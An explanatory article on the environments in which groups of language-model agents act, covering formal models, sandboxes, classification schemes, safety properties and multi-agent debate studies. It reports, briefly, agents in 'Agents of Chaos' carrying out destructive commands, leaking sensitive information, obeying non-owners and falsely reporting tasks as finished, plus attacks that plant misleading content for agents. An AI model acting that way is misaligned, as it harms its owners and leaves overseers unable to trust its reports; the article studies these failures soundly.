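# The environments in which groups of language-model agents act, and what each means for safety

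## What is an environment for a group of language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads information, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that affect one another, whether by sending messages or working on the same things. Their environment is everything outside the agents that they can both observe and change. It may be a board game, a customer database, a mailbox or a floor full of robots.

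How much harm a mistake does depends largely on the environment. Suppose a warehouse must deliver 40 boxes of cleaning fluid to a hospital by 4 p.m. One agent handles the order, and two dispatcher agents each direct half of the robots that carry goods from the shelves to the loading bay. The order agent misreads 40 as 400, and the dispatchers both plan to send robots down aisle 4 in the same minute. This plan might waste a few seconds of computing or start a fire, depending on what receives the agents' messages and acts on them.

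### The agent loop

A language model alone only produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code around the model. The harness builds the prompt (the text the model reads), runs the tools the model requests and tracks the task's progress.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the harness executes it and adds the output to the end of the prompt, and the model continues from there. The cycle stops when the model produces a message with no tool call. In the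 warehouse, if the order agent called for a stock count, the harness would query the database and add the number to the agent's prompt.

An agent's closing message often matters less than what the agent changed in its environment. As Bolin points out, a programming agent's main output is often the code it changed on the user's machine. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, so someone who grades only the transcript can pass an agent that booked nothing.

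The loop also limits what an agent can take into account. The prompt grows with every step, but a model can process only a fixed amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the older material with a shorter substitute. An agent knows about its own past only from what is still in the window and any notes the harness keeps for it.

In a group of agents, each agent's messages become part of what the others read. The survey *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these groups from single-agent systems by their variety of agent roles, the interaction between agents and the decisions they reach collectively. The order agent's message "400 boxes" enters a dispatcher's prompt much as a database result would, and nothing in the text marks it as less reliable.

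### The formal description

Researchers often describe such a shared environment as a *partially observable stochastic game*. "Game" here is a mathematical term for any situation in which several parties act and the result depends on all of them. "Stochastic" means that chance may affect what happens next, and "partially observable" that an agent may see only part of the situation. *SOM* (2026), a paper on agents that model their opponents, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) both use this description. Its parts, with the warehouse filled in, are these:

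- **N**, the set of agents: the order agent and the two dispatchers.
- **S**, the set of possible states. One state *s* is a complete description of the environment at one moment, with the position of every box and robot and the contents of every open order.
- **Aᵢ**, the actions available to agent *i*. The actions that all the agents take at one step form the joint action *a* = (a₁, a₂, a₃).
- **P(s′ | s, a)**, the transition rule: the probability that the next state is *s′*, given that the present state is *s* and the agents take the joint action *a*.
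- **Oᵢ**, the observations that agent *i* can receive. A further rule gives the probability of each observation, given the state and the agents' last actions. A dispatcher may see its own robots but not its colleague's.
- **Rᵢ(s, a, s′)**, the reward: a number that scores the step from *s* to *s′* for agent *i*, such as one point for each box that arrives on time.

A complete specification also needs a rule for choosing the starting state, a number of steps, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At each step, agent *i* has a history *hᵢ* of its observations, actions and rewards so far. Its policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), gives the probability of each action given that history. For a language-model agent, the history is roughly the prompt, and the model and its harness together form the policy.

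Groups differ from single agents in that the transition rule depends on the joint action. Either dispatcher can safely send a robot down aisle 4 unless the other does the same, in which case the robots collide. A tester who examined each dispatcher alone would therefore find nothing wrong with either.

Partial observability makes this kind of accident more likely. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy as examples of games that hide part of the state, and notes that agents in such games often have to communicate to coordinate. Two dispatchers would need to communicate less if each could see the whole floor.

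The rewards determine whether the agents cooperate or compete. If all three agents receive the same score for an on-time delivery, the game is cooperative. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) studies this case. In its setup, the environment combines the agents' responses into a joint action, updates the task and returns new observations and rewards. If each dispatcher instead earned points only for its own loads, the two dispatchers would compete for the aisle.

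The mathematics is older than language models and fits them a little awkwardly, because a language model can write anything, whereas a chess program picks from a list of legal moves. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena in which models play strategic games, counts every possible text as an action, defines a smaller set of admissible actions, and uses error rules for the rest. A warehouse simulator would need the same arrangement for an agent that ordered a robot to a nonexistent aisle.

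Work on environments has so far focused mainly on single agents. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that existing environments suit multi-agent settings poorly. Of the 33 games it lists, 14 have more than one agent, but none of its 22 environments for operating websites, phones and desktop computers does.

### When the transcript is the whole state

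Suppose now that the warehouse has no shelves, robots or database, and that the three agents can only discuss the delivery. The formal description still applies, but most of it becomes trivial. *Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models a conversation between two agents in this way. The state is a description of the scenario plus the conversation so far, an action is one utterance, and the transition rule adds the utterance to the history. In *DEMO* (2024), the characters, their goals and the scene stay fixed, and only the dialogue history changes. For larger groups, *TodyComm* (2026) likewise defines the state as the question plus all the agents' responses so far.

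In symbols, if *sₜ* is the transcript at step *t* and *mₜ* is the next message, then

sₜ₊₁ = [sₜ, mₜ],

the old transcript with one more message at the end. Several things follow from this. Chance plays no part once an agent has written its message. No action can fail, since there is no lock, empty shelf or declined payment to stop it. And no action removes anything: an agent that withdraws the figure of 400 does so by adding another message, and the mistaken one stays in the record. Above all, nothing outside the conversation can contradict the agents. In a simulator the order for 400 boxes might run up against a stock of 60. In a discussion, only another agent can catch it.

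Guo and colleagues classify discussions in which agents only exchange messages under "none", one of their three kinds of environment. It would be more exact to say that these discussions have no state beyond the messages. The agents still observe and change the transcript, which is also the outcome.

Whether the transcript is the whole shared state depends on which participants count as agents. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) trains an agent to talk to a simulated customer. There too the state is the full dialogue history, but the customer's replies depend on a profile that the agent never sees. The customer is part of the environment, so the environment includes this profile as well as the transcript. If the customer is instead counted as a second agent, the profile becomes that agent's private instructions and the transcript is again the whole shared state.

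A discussion leaves this category when the agents are given tools. *MADBench* (2026), a security benchmark for debates between agents, gives the debaters a shared workspace and distinguishes read tools, which return information and change nothing, from write tools, which alter the workspace or act on something external. With a read tool, the warehouse agents can check the stock level, so they observe more than messages, but they still act only by sending messages. With a write tool, one of them can place the order. The effect is much the same if the agents have no write tool but another program carries out whatever they agree on. The benchmark's definitions include this indirect influence, which a debater has on any later write action through the answer it reports.

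### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Much writing about agents uses the word "sandbox" for two different things. Guo and colleagues use it for a simulated or virtual environment that people have built, where agents can try out actions and strategies. One of their examples is the party game Werewolf, with software that sets the cycle of day and night, the voting and the rewards. In computer security, the word means a barrier. One definition in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, is "a restricted, controlled execution environment" that keeps software from accessing any resource it isn't authorised to use.

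In a *simulated world*, events only represent real ones, so the boxes are numbers and no real hospital is waiting for them. An *isolated test environment* limits what a program can reach. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes this second kind. The institute's testing software stays outside the barrier and sends in the commands that the model requests. The institute grades isolation on three things: which tools the model has, how well the barrier protects the host computer, and what the model can contact over the network.

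A system can have either property without the other. A warehouse simulator on an ordinary laptop with an open internet connection is simulated but not closed off, so an agent in it that can run commands could contact a real supplier. If agents instead repair a copy of the warehouse's actual software on a closed-off computer, the code and its faults are real, but the agents cannot reach the running system. A simulator on the closed-off computer would have both properties, while the live ordering system has neither.

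Isolation can also be partial. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex covers only the tool that runs commands on the user's machine, and that tools the user connects from other providers must supply their own safeguards. Knowing that an agent "runs in a sandbox" therefore tells us little unless we also know what kind of sandbox it is and which tools it covers.

### One delivery in four environments

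If the agents can **only discuss**, the faulty plan changes nothing but a transcript, and the operator can delete the file and start again. The plan does no harm unless a person or a program carries it out.

In **a simulator**, the plan produces 360 surplus boxes and two wrecked robots, all simulated, and a reset restores the starting state. If the simulator is properly isolated, the danger is that people will draw wrong conclusions from it. Its transition rule only approximates that of a real warehouse, and how closely it does so is called the simulator's fidelity. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) criticize existing warehouse simulators for often leaving out differences in how robots move and random failures during a task. When they built a simulator that included both, leading algorithms often faltered.

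A simulator can idealise what agents know as well as how robots move. *PIP-LLM* (2025) uses a language model to turn plain-language instructions into plans for a team of robots. It was tested on 12 robots in a simulated warehouse, then demonstrated with physical ones. The simulated experiments assumed that the positions and conditions of robots and objects were known. Two dispatchers with that information might never have chosen the same aisle, so a test that found no problems in such a simulator would be weak evidence of how dispatchers without it would behave.

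In a **live ordering system**, a supplier ships 400 boxes. The warehouse pays for them, the supplier's staff pack them, and another customer may go short. If someone notices within the hour, a cancellation may undo most of this. After that, fixing it takes returns, refunds and apologies. In either case, the time already spent can't be recovered.

Mistakes like this have already happened. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reports on a small Swedish café whose AI manager deals with real wholesalers. The manager ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. On other days it missed the bakeries' deadlines, and the staff had to drop sandwiches from the menu. According to the report, the likely cause was that earlier orders had fallen out of the agent's context window, so it had no record of them. Willison (2026), a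 software developer who writes about AI, objected more to the time such agents take from people who never agreed to the experiment than to the mistaken orders. Suppliers received repeated emails about the agent's mistakes, and the police had to send back a permit application that included a sketch of a street the agent had never seen.

A shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office is more like the three-agent warehouse. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop's first AI shopkeeper lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. The company then put another agent in charge as chief executive, over two that ran operations. This supervision could reduce later losses but could not reverse the cube sales. Direct discounts fell by about 80 percent, though The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*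 calls the results mixed.

**Real robots.** The two loads meet in aisle 4. At best the robots stop and a worker untangles them, but they could also hit the worker, spill the fluid or catch fire. In July 2021 three robots collided at a warehouse of the British online grocer Ocado and started a fire (Bateman, 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). Around 800 staff left the building, and about 100 firefighters attended and needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control (London Fire Brigade, 2021, *Fire at commercial property*). No injuries were reported. Neither account describes the robots as language-model agents, so the fire is not evidence of how such agents behave. But it shows that one collision between robots can affect staff, fire crews and customers, whose orders Ocado cancelled. Customers could order again the following week, but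 a burnt building takes far longer to replace, and a serious injury may be permanent.

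## How are these environments classified, and what does the classification miss?

Guo and colleagues sort the environments of agent groups into three kinds. "Sandbox" covers simulated worlds. "None" covers discussions, such as debates in which agents argue a question until they agree. "Physical" covers real-world environments where agents interact with objects and have to obey the laws of physics, as when robots sweep a floor or pack groceries.

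The survey's main table has 31 rows, a few of which combine two papers on the same game. Sixteen rows are labeled "sandbox", eleven "none", two "physical", and two both "sandbox" and "physical".

Most of these labels can be explained by another column of the table, which lists where the agents get feedback. All eleven rows under "none" list only interaction with other agents, while all but one of the other twenty list the environment. The exception is a set of classic psychology experiments that researchers repeated on language models in question-and-answer form. So the labels mostly show whether anything besides another agent responds to what an agent does, which matters because such a response can expose a mistake.

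But the labels describe how agents perceive and act on their surroundings, and Guo and colleagues did not design them to measure risk. Several entries show why it would be a mistake to take "none" to mean harmless or "physical" to mean dangerous.

### Entries that fit their labels badly

One of the two purely "physical" entries is a laboratory project in which agents and human experts work together to make complex materials. The other, *TradingGPT* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), describes a group of agents that trade shares, each with its own industries and appetite for risk. An agent reads prices and news, retrieves relevant memories and picks one of five recommendations, from "significantly increase position" to "significantly decrease position". Agents that trade the same share then debate it.

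Nothing in this design is physical, and the agents weren't trading on a market when the paper appeared. The data were prices, news and one investment firm's trading records from August 2020 to August 2023. The plan was to train the agents on the first two and a half years and back-test them on the last six months, which means trying out their strategy on past prices. The paper reports no trading results. In terms of the formal description, the agents' joint action changes their own simulated holdings but can't affect the next price, which is already in the data. If someone connected the system to a real broker, it would trade with real money, and large orders might move the price for other investors. The system would then be live, but still digital rather than physical. Perhaps Guo and colleagues chose the label because the prices were real.

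Two robot studies carry both labels. RoCo gives each robot arm its own language model. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways for language models to plan for a group of robots, ranging from one central planner to a separate model for every robot. It used four simplified two-dimensional tasks with up to 32 robots, and a three-dimensional simulation with three or six robot arms. If two robots in the simulated warehouse end up in the same place, the trial counts as a failure and the next one starts. "Physical" describes the planners' intended use, but the agents in this study acted only in simulation.

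The entry for *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) under "none" is just as odd. The paper presents a tool for people who want to start a community on Reddit. The designer enters the community's purpose, its rules and about ten typical members. GPT-3, an early large language model, expands these into 1,000 invented members and writes their posts and replies, including those of trolls. The designer can then change a rule or step in as a moderator and see how the discussion shifts.

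Guo and colleagues themselves call this a simulated community. The label "none" can still be defended, because the rules only influence what the model writes, whereas software runs the voting in the game Werewolf, which is labelled "sandbox". But the classification gives a forum with a thousand invented members the same label as a debate about a maths problem. It also labels a variant of the board game Diplomacy "sandbox" and a simulation of war between countries "none".

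Guo and colleagues classify software development as "sandbox" because they count the code interpreter, the program that runs the agents' code, as a simulated environment. But the interpreter really runs the code. If an agent's program deletes a file, the file is gone, and how much that matters depends on whose file it was and whether the interpreter is isolated. Using "sandbox" this way confuses simulated worlds with isolated test environments.

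### What other classifications are for

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also uses three kinds of environment, but sorts them by what agents perceive. In a text-based environment, everything reaches the agent as language. A virtual sandbox adds a visible world that people can extend, such as a town map or the game Minecraft. A physical environment adds real objects, so the agent must interpret sights and sounds and move precisely. This classification is useful for working out what abilities an agent needs.

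The classification is much less helpful for judging the consequences of an agent's actions. Its text-based category includes both web pages and a scene from an adventure game in which the player stands in a field near a small mailbox. If an agent operated the game's mailbox and a real email account through text, both would count as the same kind of environment, although only the email account could send a message to a supplier.

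The survey *Exploring Large Language Model Based Intelligent Agents* (2024) sorts environments by field of use: computer, gaming, coding, real-world and simulation. For each field, it lists what agents can do, such as query a database, debug a program or control a drone. A developer can use it to look up methods for a particular job. But the categories don't separate real environments from simulated ones. "Computer" includes both WebArena, a set of websites that researchers host themselves, and WebGPT, which uses search engines to find documents. "Real-world" includes a competition for robot assistants that work in a simulated physical environment.

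In their 2026 survey of agent environments, Li and colleagues give up single labels and describe each environment by eight attributes:

- **Symbolic or neural:** whether written code or a neural network works out what happens next.
- **Open-loop or closed-loop:** whether the agent plans everything from its first observation or receives new observations as it goes.
- **Online or offline:** whether the agent really acts in the environment, or a tester only compares its next action with one from a recording.
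- **Fully or partially observable:** whether the agent can see the whole state.
- **Deterministic or nondeterministic:** whether the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- **Discrete or continuous:** whether the agent picks from a fixed set of actions or sets exact values, such as a steering angle.
- **Unimodal or multimodal:** whether the agent gets one type of input or several, such as text and images.
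- **Single-agent or multi-agent:** whether one agent's actions or several agents' joint actions determine what happens.

These attributes suit people who build environments for training and testing, but none of them indicates whether an action affects anyone outside the environment. "Online" means only that the agent interacts with the environment, so WebArena's private copies qualify. The examples of "nondeterministic" environments include live websites, where updates and pop-ups make it hard to predict what the agent will see next, and a grid game in which the player can slip on ice.

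Suppose the warehouse made a copy of its ordering system that behaved exactly like the original but had no connection to any supplier. The two would match on all eight attributes, but an order for 400 boxes would bring a lorry in the original and only change a number in a database in the copy. Li and colleagues define agentic environments as systems that simulate real-world scenarios, though, partly because practising in the real world is expensive and risky, so the original system was not their main subject.

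*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) comes closest to a classification for safety. It sorts environments into simulated, mediated and physical, based on how long changes last, whether anyone can reverse them and how they affect others. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output and decide what to do about it. The paper combines the type of environment with how much control the agent has to give a score from E.0 to E.5. The Go-playing program AlphaGo gets E.1, ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 and a Waymo self-driving car gets E.4.

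An agent that places its own orders fits none of the three types of environment, because it deals with the supplier without a person in between and handles no physical objects. The same problem arises when the paper classifies Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model with access to tools. The paper gives the model a score of E.3 and places it mainly in a mediated environment, but adds that it can also affect the world more directly through computer commands.

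### The gap: live digital systems

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports the clearest example of what these schemes miss. Researchers gave a group of agents ordinary office software, including email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord, along with lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes trying to make them fail. The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands.

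The label "none" is wrong because the agents changed files, and "physical" doesn't fit because they moved no objects. "Sandbox" is the only remaining label, but the accounts, files and people were real. The laboratory setting limited the damage, but the same tools in a company would give agents access to its customers and suppliers. Such access led to the Swedish café's unwanted napkins and tomatoes.

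Widening "physical" to mean "real" would make room for a mailbox, but it would also group together environments with different dangers and safeguards. A robot can injure someone within a second, and a speed limit or an emergency stop can prevent it. A speed limit on robots would not stop a mistaken order, which may go unnoticed for days, though the supplier may be willing to cancel it. A digital agent can also send the same mistake to a thousand people at once, while a robot is in one place at a time. Widening "sandbox" to cover everything digital would be worse, because the word suggests safety and would then apply to systems that can spend money.

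The omission is understandable, because the entries in Guo and colleagues' table date from 2022 and 2023 and most are games, simulations, debates or programming exercises. Agents have since become common on live systems, so a fourth label now seems necessary.

An evaluator needs to know some particular properties of a system as well as its label. Mixed cases, such as the simulated society Emergence World, fit no single label, and an operator can move a system from one kind to another by giving it one more tool. The software in which people develop and test agents can also have weaknesses of its own, and *AI Agents Under Threat* (2024), a survey of security problems, gives it a separate heading.

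### Seven properties that matter for safety

The most important property is the degree to which the agents' actions have **outside effects**, meaning changes to people or systems beyond the intended environment. For markets in which agents trade with one another, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines "permeability" as how much events inside the market influence the outside and vice versa. The paper argues that a completely sealed market would be useless, because its agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses at some point. Designers can make a market less permeable, for example by giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. But no single company can set a market's permeability, because it depends on the choices of everyone who connects to the market. For a smaller system, an evaluator can list the ways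 out: network connections, payment methods, and people or programs that act on the agents' conclusions.

**Reversibility** is how much of the damage someone can undo, and how hard that is. It can vary widely within one system. In *Agents of Chaos*, the destructive commands and the disclosures happened on the same kind of machine. A backup may restore a deleted file, and resetting the software to its starting state repairs that kind of damage, but neither can make a person forget a secret.

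It also matters **who is exposed** and whether they agreed to it. Park and colleagues give this as a reason to simulate communities, because testing an unfinished design on real users can harm people who may not know about the experiment. In a simulated community, the person who reads the trolls' posts is the designer, who chose to. The researchers in *Agents of Chaos* also knew what they were dealing with, but the café's suppliers had no say.

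The **channels between agents** include their shared environment as well as their messages. One dispatcher can affect the other by leaving a robot parked in aisle 4, or by editing a file that both of them read. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) treats messages between agents and contact with the environment as separate sources of danger. An attacker might change, replay or hold back a message, or plant misleading content in something an agent will look up. Blocking one route leaves the other open. *Agents of Chaos* reports that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another.

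**What overseers can see** depends on where the state is. A game server holds the complete state of a game of Werewolf. When agents order from a supplier, part of the state is in the supplier's computers and part is on a lorry, so overseers have only a partial view, as the agents do. They can't make up for this by asking the agents, because in several of the cases in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for anyone to check each one as it happens.

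**Fidelity** determines how much confidence a good test result justifies. Chen and colleagues' results incidentally show how much it can matter. Their first box-moving task assumes that collisions never happen, and their best planning method succeeded in 82.5 percent of trials. The next task is similar, but robots have to pass boxes via the corners of a grid, and two boxes on the same corner count as a collision. There, the same method succeeded in 57.5 percent of trials. The three-dimensional simulation adds other difficulties, such as boxes that slip out of a gripper.

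A simulation can also be faithful in one respect and unproven in another. Park and colleagues recreated 50 Reddit communities that had started after GPT-3's release, and showed people pairs of conversations, one real and one generated. People picked the wrong one 41 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that the conversations look real, but not that a new community would develop as the simulation did. Park and colleagues don't offer the tool as a way to predict that.

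Fidelity is especially uncertain when a language model simulates the environment by generating the result of each action. *EnvSimBench* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically measured how faithful such environments are, and proposes checking the model's answers against programs that carry out the actions. Even a good test can be narrow, and a decision-maker may still treat it as proof that a system is safe to release. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) lists this as a separate threat.

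The last property is **running time**. Some problems only appear after a while, as when the café manager's earlier orders dropped out of its context window. Simulated time is a poor guide to whether such problems will appear. TradingGPT's test data cover six months of trading, but a computer can process them in less time than that, and outsiders don't get six months to find a way to cheat the agents.

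Combining all this into one score would hide what an evaluator needs to know. Under the E.0 to E.5 scheme, an agent with little control over a physical environment and an agent with moderate control over a mediated one both get E.3, but the first may need an emergency stop, while the second may need a person who checks its advice carefully.

### Eight systems compared

The ratings below are judgements made for this reference. They apply to each system as its makers or Guo and colleagues described it, and a new tool or connection could change any of them. "Shop" means the shop in Anthropic's office, and "materials laboratory" means the project that Guo and colleagues file under "physical".

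| System | Outside effects | Reversibility | Who is exposed | Channels between agents | What overseers can see | Fidelity | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate about a maths problem | None, unless someone acts on the answer | Full | People who rely on the answer | Messages | Every message | High: the problem is the real task | A few rounds |
| *Social Simulacra* | None directly | Full | The designer | Posts and replies | Every post | High for single conversations, unknown for whole communities | Short |
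| Werewolf | None | Full | Nobody outside | Discussion and votes | The whole game | High for the game, low for deception in real life | One game |
| TradingGPT on past prices | None | Full | Nobody, until it trades for real | Debates | Memories and pretend trades | Medium: real prices that don't react | Six months of test data, quickly replayed |
| Robot simulations by Chen and colleagues | None | Full | Nobody | Dialogue, or a central planner | The whole simulation | Low to medium | Until success, failure or a step limit |
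| *Agents of Chaos* | Medium: real accounts and files in a laboratory | Partial: files perhaps, secrets no | The researchers and anyone whose data the agents hold | Chat and other shared systems | Chats and system state, but agents' reports can be false | High for the tools, medium for the users | Two weeks |
| Shop | Medium: real money and goods | Partial: most sales are final | Customers and the company | Messages between managing and operating agents | Messages and sales, but not customers' motives | High: it is a real shop | Months |
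| Materials laboratory | High: real chemicals and equipment | Low: used materials are gone | Laboratory staff | Messages, with human experts at the centre | Most decisions, since experts review them | High: the experiments are real | Repeated experiments |

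## What can go wrong when agents only talk to each other?

A debate about a maths problem is probably the safest of the eight systems compared above. Agents that only talk can still argue one another out of correct answers, agree on the same mistake or pass on harmful instructions. These failures affect the world outside the conversation as soon as someone acts on the result.

### How a debate works

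Most of the evidence comes from multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading one another's. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the procedure that most later studies follow:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning, then gives an updated answer.
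3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The group's answer is the one the agents have converged on. If they still disagree, the majority decides.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent calculated a total of 225 gems, and the other calculated 595, which is correct. After reading the other's solution, the first agent changed its answer to 560, and a round later it accepted 595.

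Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67.0 percent of the time, a majority vote without discussion 69.0 percent and a debate 81.8 percent. On 100 school maths problems the figures were 77, 81 and 85 percent, and the gap between voting and debate there is small enough to be chance. In some debates every agent started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer, which a vote on their initial answers could not have done. In others the agents settled on a wrong answer and confidently confirmed it.

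### When another agent can catch a mistake

In a pure discussion, only another agent can catch the mistaken order for 400 boxes. A dispatcher will object only if something in its own prompt or training suggests that 400 is too many. If all three agents have read the same smudged form, they may all accept the figure.

Debate is more likely to work on a maths problem, because the problem contains everything needed to solve it and an agent can find another's mistake by checking the steps. The warehouse agents couldn't find out what the hospital ordered by checking each other's reasoning. Many tests of debate use maths problems, so their results may be better than debate would achieve on questions about the current state of a warehouse.

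Agents can also correct one another by voting, without any discussion. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's error doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time, 8.4 percentage points more than a single agent. But if each agent were right only 30 percent of the time, voting would lower accuracy to 21.6 percent.

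The gain depends on independence. Suppose that on a share *c* of questions all three agents simply give the answer that one of them would have given, and that they answer independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then *c*, and the majority is right 78.4 − 8.4*c* percent of the time. *TRACE* (2026) gives a general formula for how many independent voters *n* correlated agents are worth:

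n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

For three agents that are each right 70 percent of the time, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Majority is right | Effective number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 74.2% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 70.8% | 1.07 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 1 |

Copies of one model share their training, so their errors are likely to be correlated before they communicate. Discussion can then make the errors even more alike.

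### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having several answers. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven tests, from arithmetic to professional medicine. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single agent averaged 72.0 percent, the best of nine debate formats 73.8 percent, and a vote on the first answers 76.9 percent. With Llama 3.1-8B, another small model, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent. Debate beat the vote on some tests. But on arithmetic, where Du and colleagues had seen a large gain from debate, Qwen's vote was right 99 percent of the time, and two rounds of open debate lowered that to 76 percent.

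Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of debate. An agent holds a weight αₖ for each possible answer *k*, and gives that answer with probability αₖ divided by the sum of all its weights. Each time the agent reads another agent's answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight.

Take an agent with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, so that it is right 70 percent of the time. It reads one answer from an equally good agent. If that answer is right, its own chance of being right rises to 8/11, and if it is wrong, the chance falls to 7/11. On average:

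0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

An agent's expected accuracy after the exchange is the same as its accuracy before, which makes accuracy a martingale. If *pₜ* is the agent's chance of being right after round *t*, and αₜ₋₁ is the agents' weights after the previous round, then E[pₜ | αₜ₋₁] = pₜ₋₁. A single debate can change an agent's accuracy a lot, but over many debates the gains and losses cancel out.

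Discussion can make a group less accurate even if the average agent stays as accurate as before. Suppose three agents are each right 70 percent of the time and make errors independently. A majority vote would be right 78.4 percent of the time. If discussion brings them all to the same answer without making any of them more accurate, the group is right only 70 percent of the time.

The key assumption is that agents only count answers. In the model, agents are no more persuaded by a good argument for the right answer than by a bad argument for the wrong one. To test what happens without this assumption, Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Average accuracy for a five-round debate rose from about 71 to 83 percent, well above the plain vote. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires an answer key. They also tried two rules that need no key and push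 agents towards the majority's answer. Both helped, but neither beat the plain vote on average.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that, under different assumptions, debate can beat the first vote. So theory alone doesn't settle whether debate helps, and we need to know how agents respond to one another's arguments.

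### Correct answers abandoned

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten different groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each group debated for two rounds on 100 questions from each of three tests, repeated five times with different random samples. Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups on common-sense questions, seven on general knowledge and four on school maths. Many of the drops were small, but one group of a Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40 to 28 percent on general knowledge. A group of two GPTs and one Mistral did slightly worse after debate on all three tests, although the stronger model had the majority.

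Agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to do so when no other agent agreed with them. Telling them that they would score points only for correct answers didn't help.

Giving way to a majority can be reasonable. Suppose an agent disagrees with two others, and all three are right 70 percent of the time with independent errors. The lone agent is right with probability 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063 and the other two with probability 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147, so the lone agent should switch. But if every agent follows this rule, the group ends up with the answer it would have reached by voting at the start, and nobody can see that one agent disagreed. The lone agent also has less reason to switch if the other two share a mistake or one has copied the other.

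Models also change their answers for reasons that have nothing to do with other agents. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports an experiment in which five agents answered 4,900 exam questions. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent reconsidered its answer under three conditions: alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. When agents reconsidered alone, their answers stayed stable in only 3,277 of 5,200 cases. A count of changed answers therefore exaggerates peer pressure unless the experimenters also have agents reconsider alone.

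In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate between agents with having each agent reconsider its answer alone. They had ten copies of a small model debate hard maths and science questions over three rounds, and repeated this with three different models. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as reconsidering alone, for equal or lower accuracy. In the worst case, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5 percent of the time, and the share of problems that at least one agent had solved was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the group got right. This gap overstates how much the groups lost by discarding correct answers, because one of ten answers to a multiple-choice question may be right by luck. Conformity was high even when each agent read the responses of only two others.

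In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave 2,400 questions to groups of three identical agents, using three open models in turn. Three rounds of debate improved on the first vote by 1.2 points with two of the models and by 0.5 points, which could be chance, with the third. But the debaters were unanimously wrong more often than agents that reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 points depending on the model.

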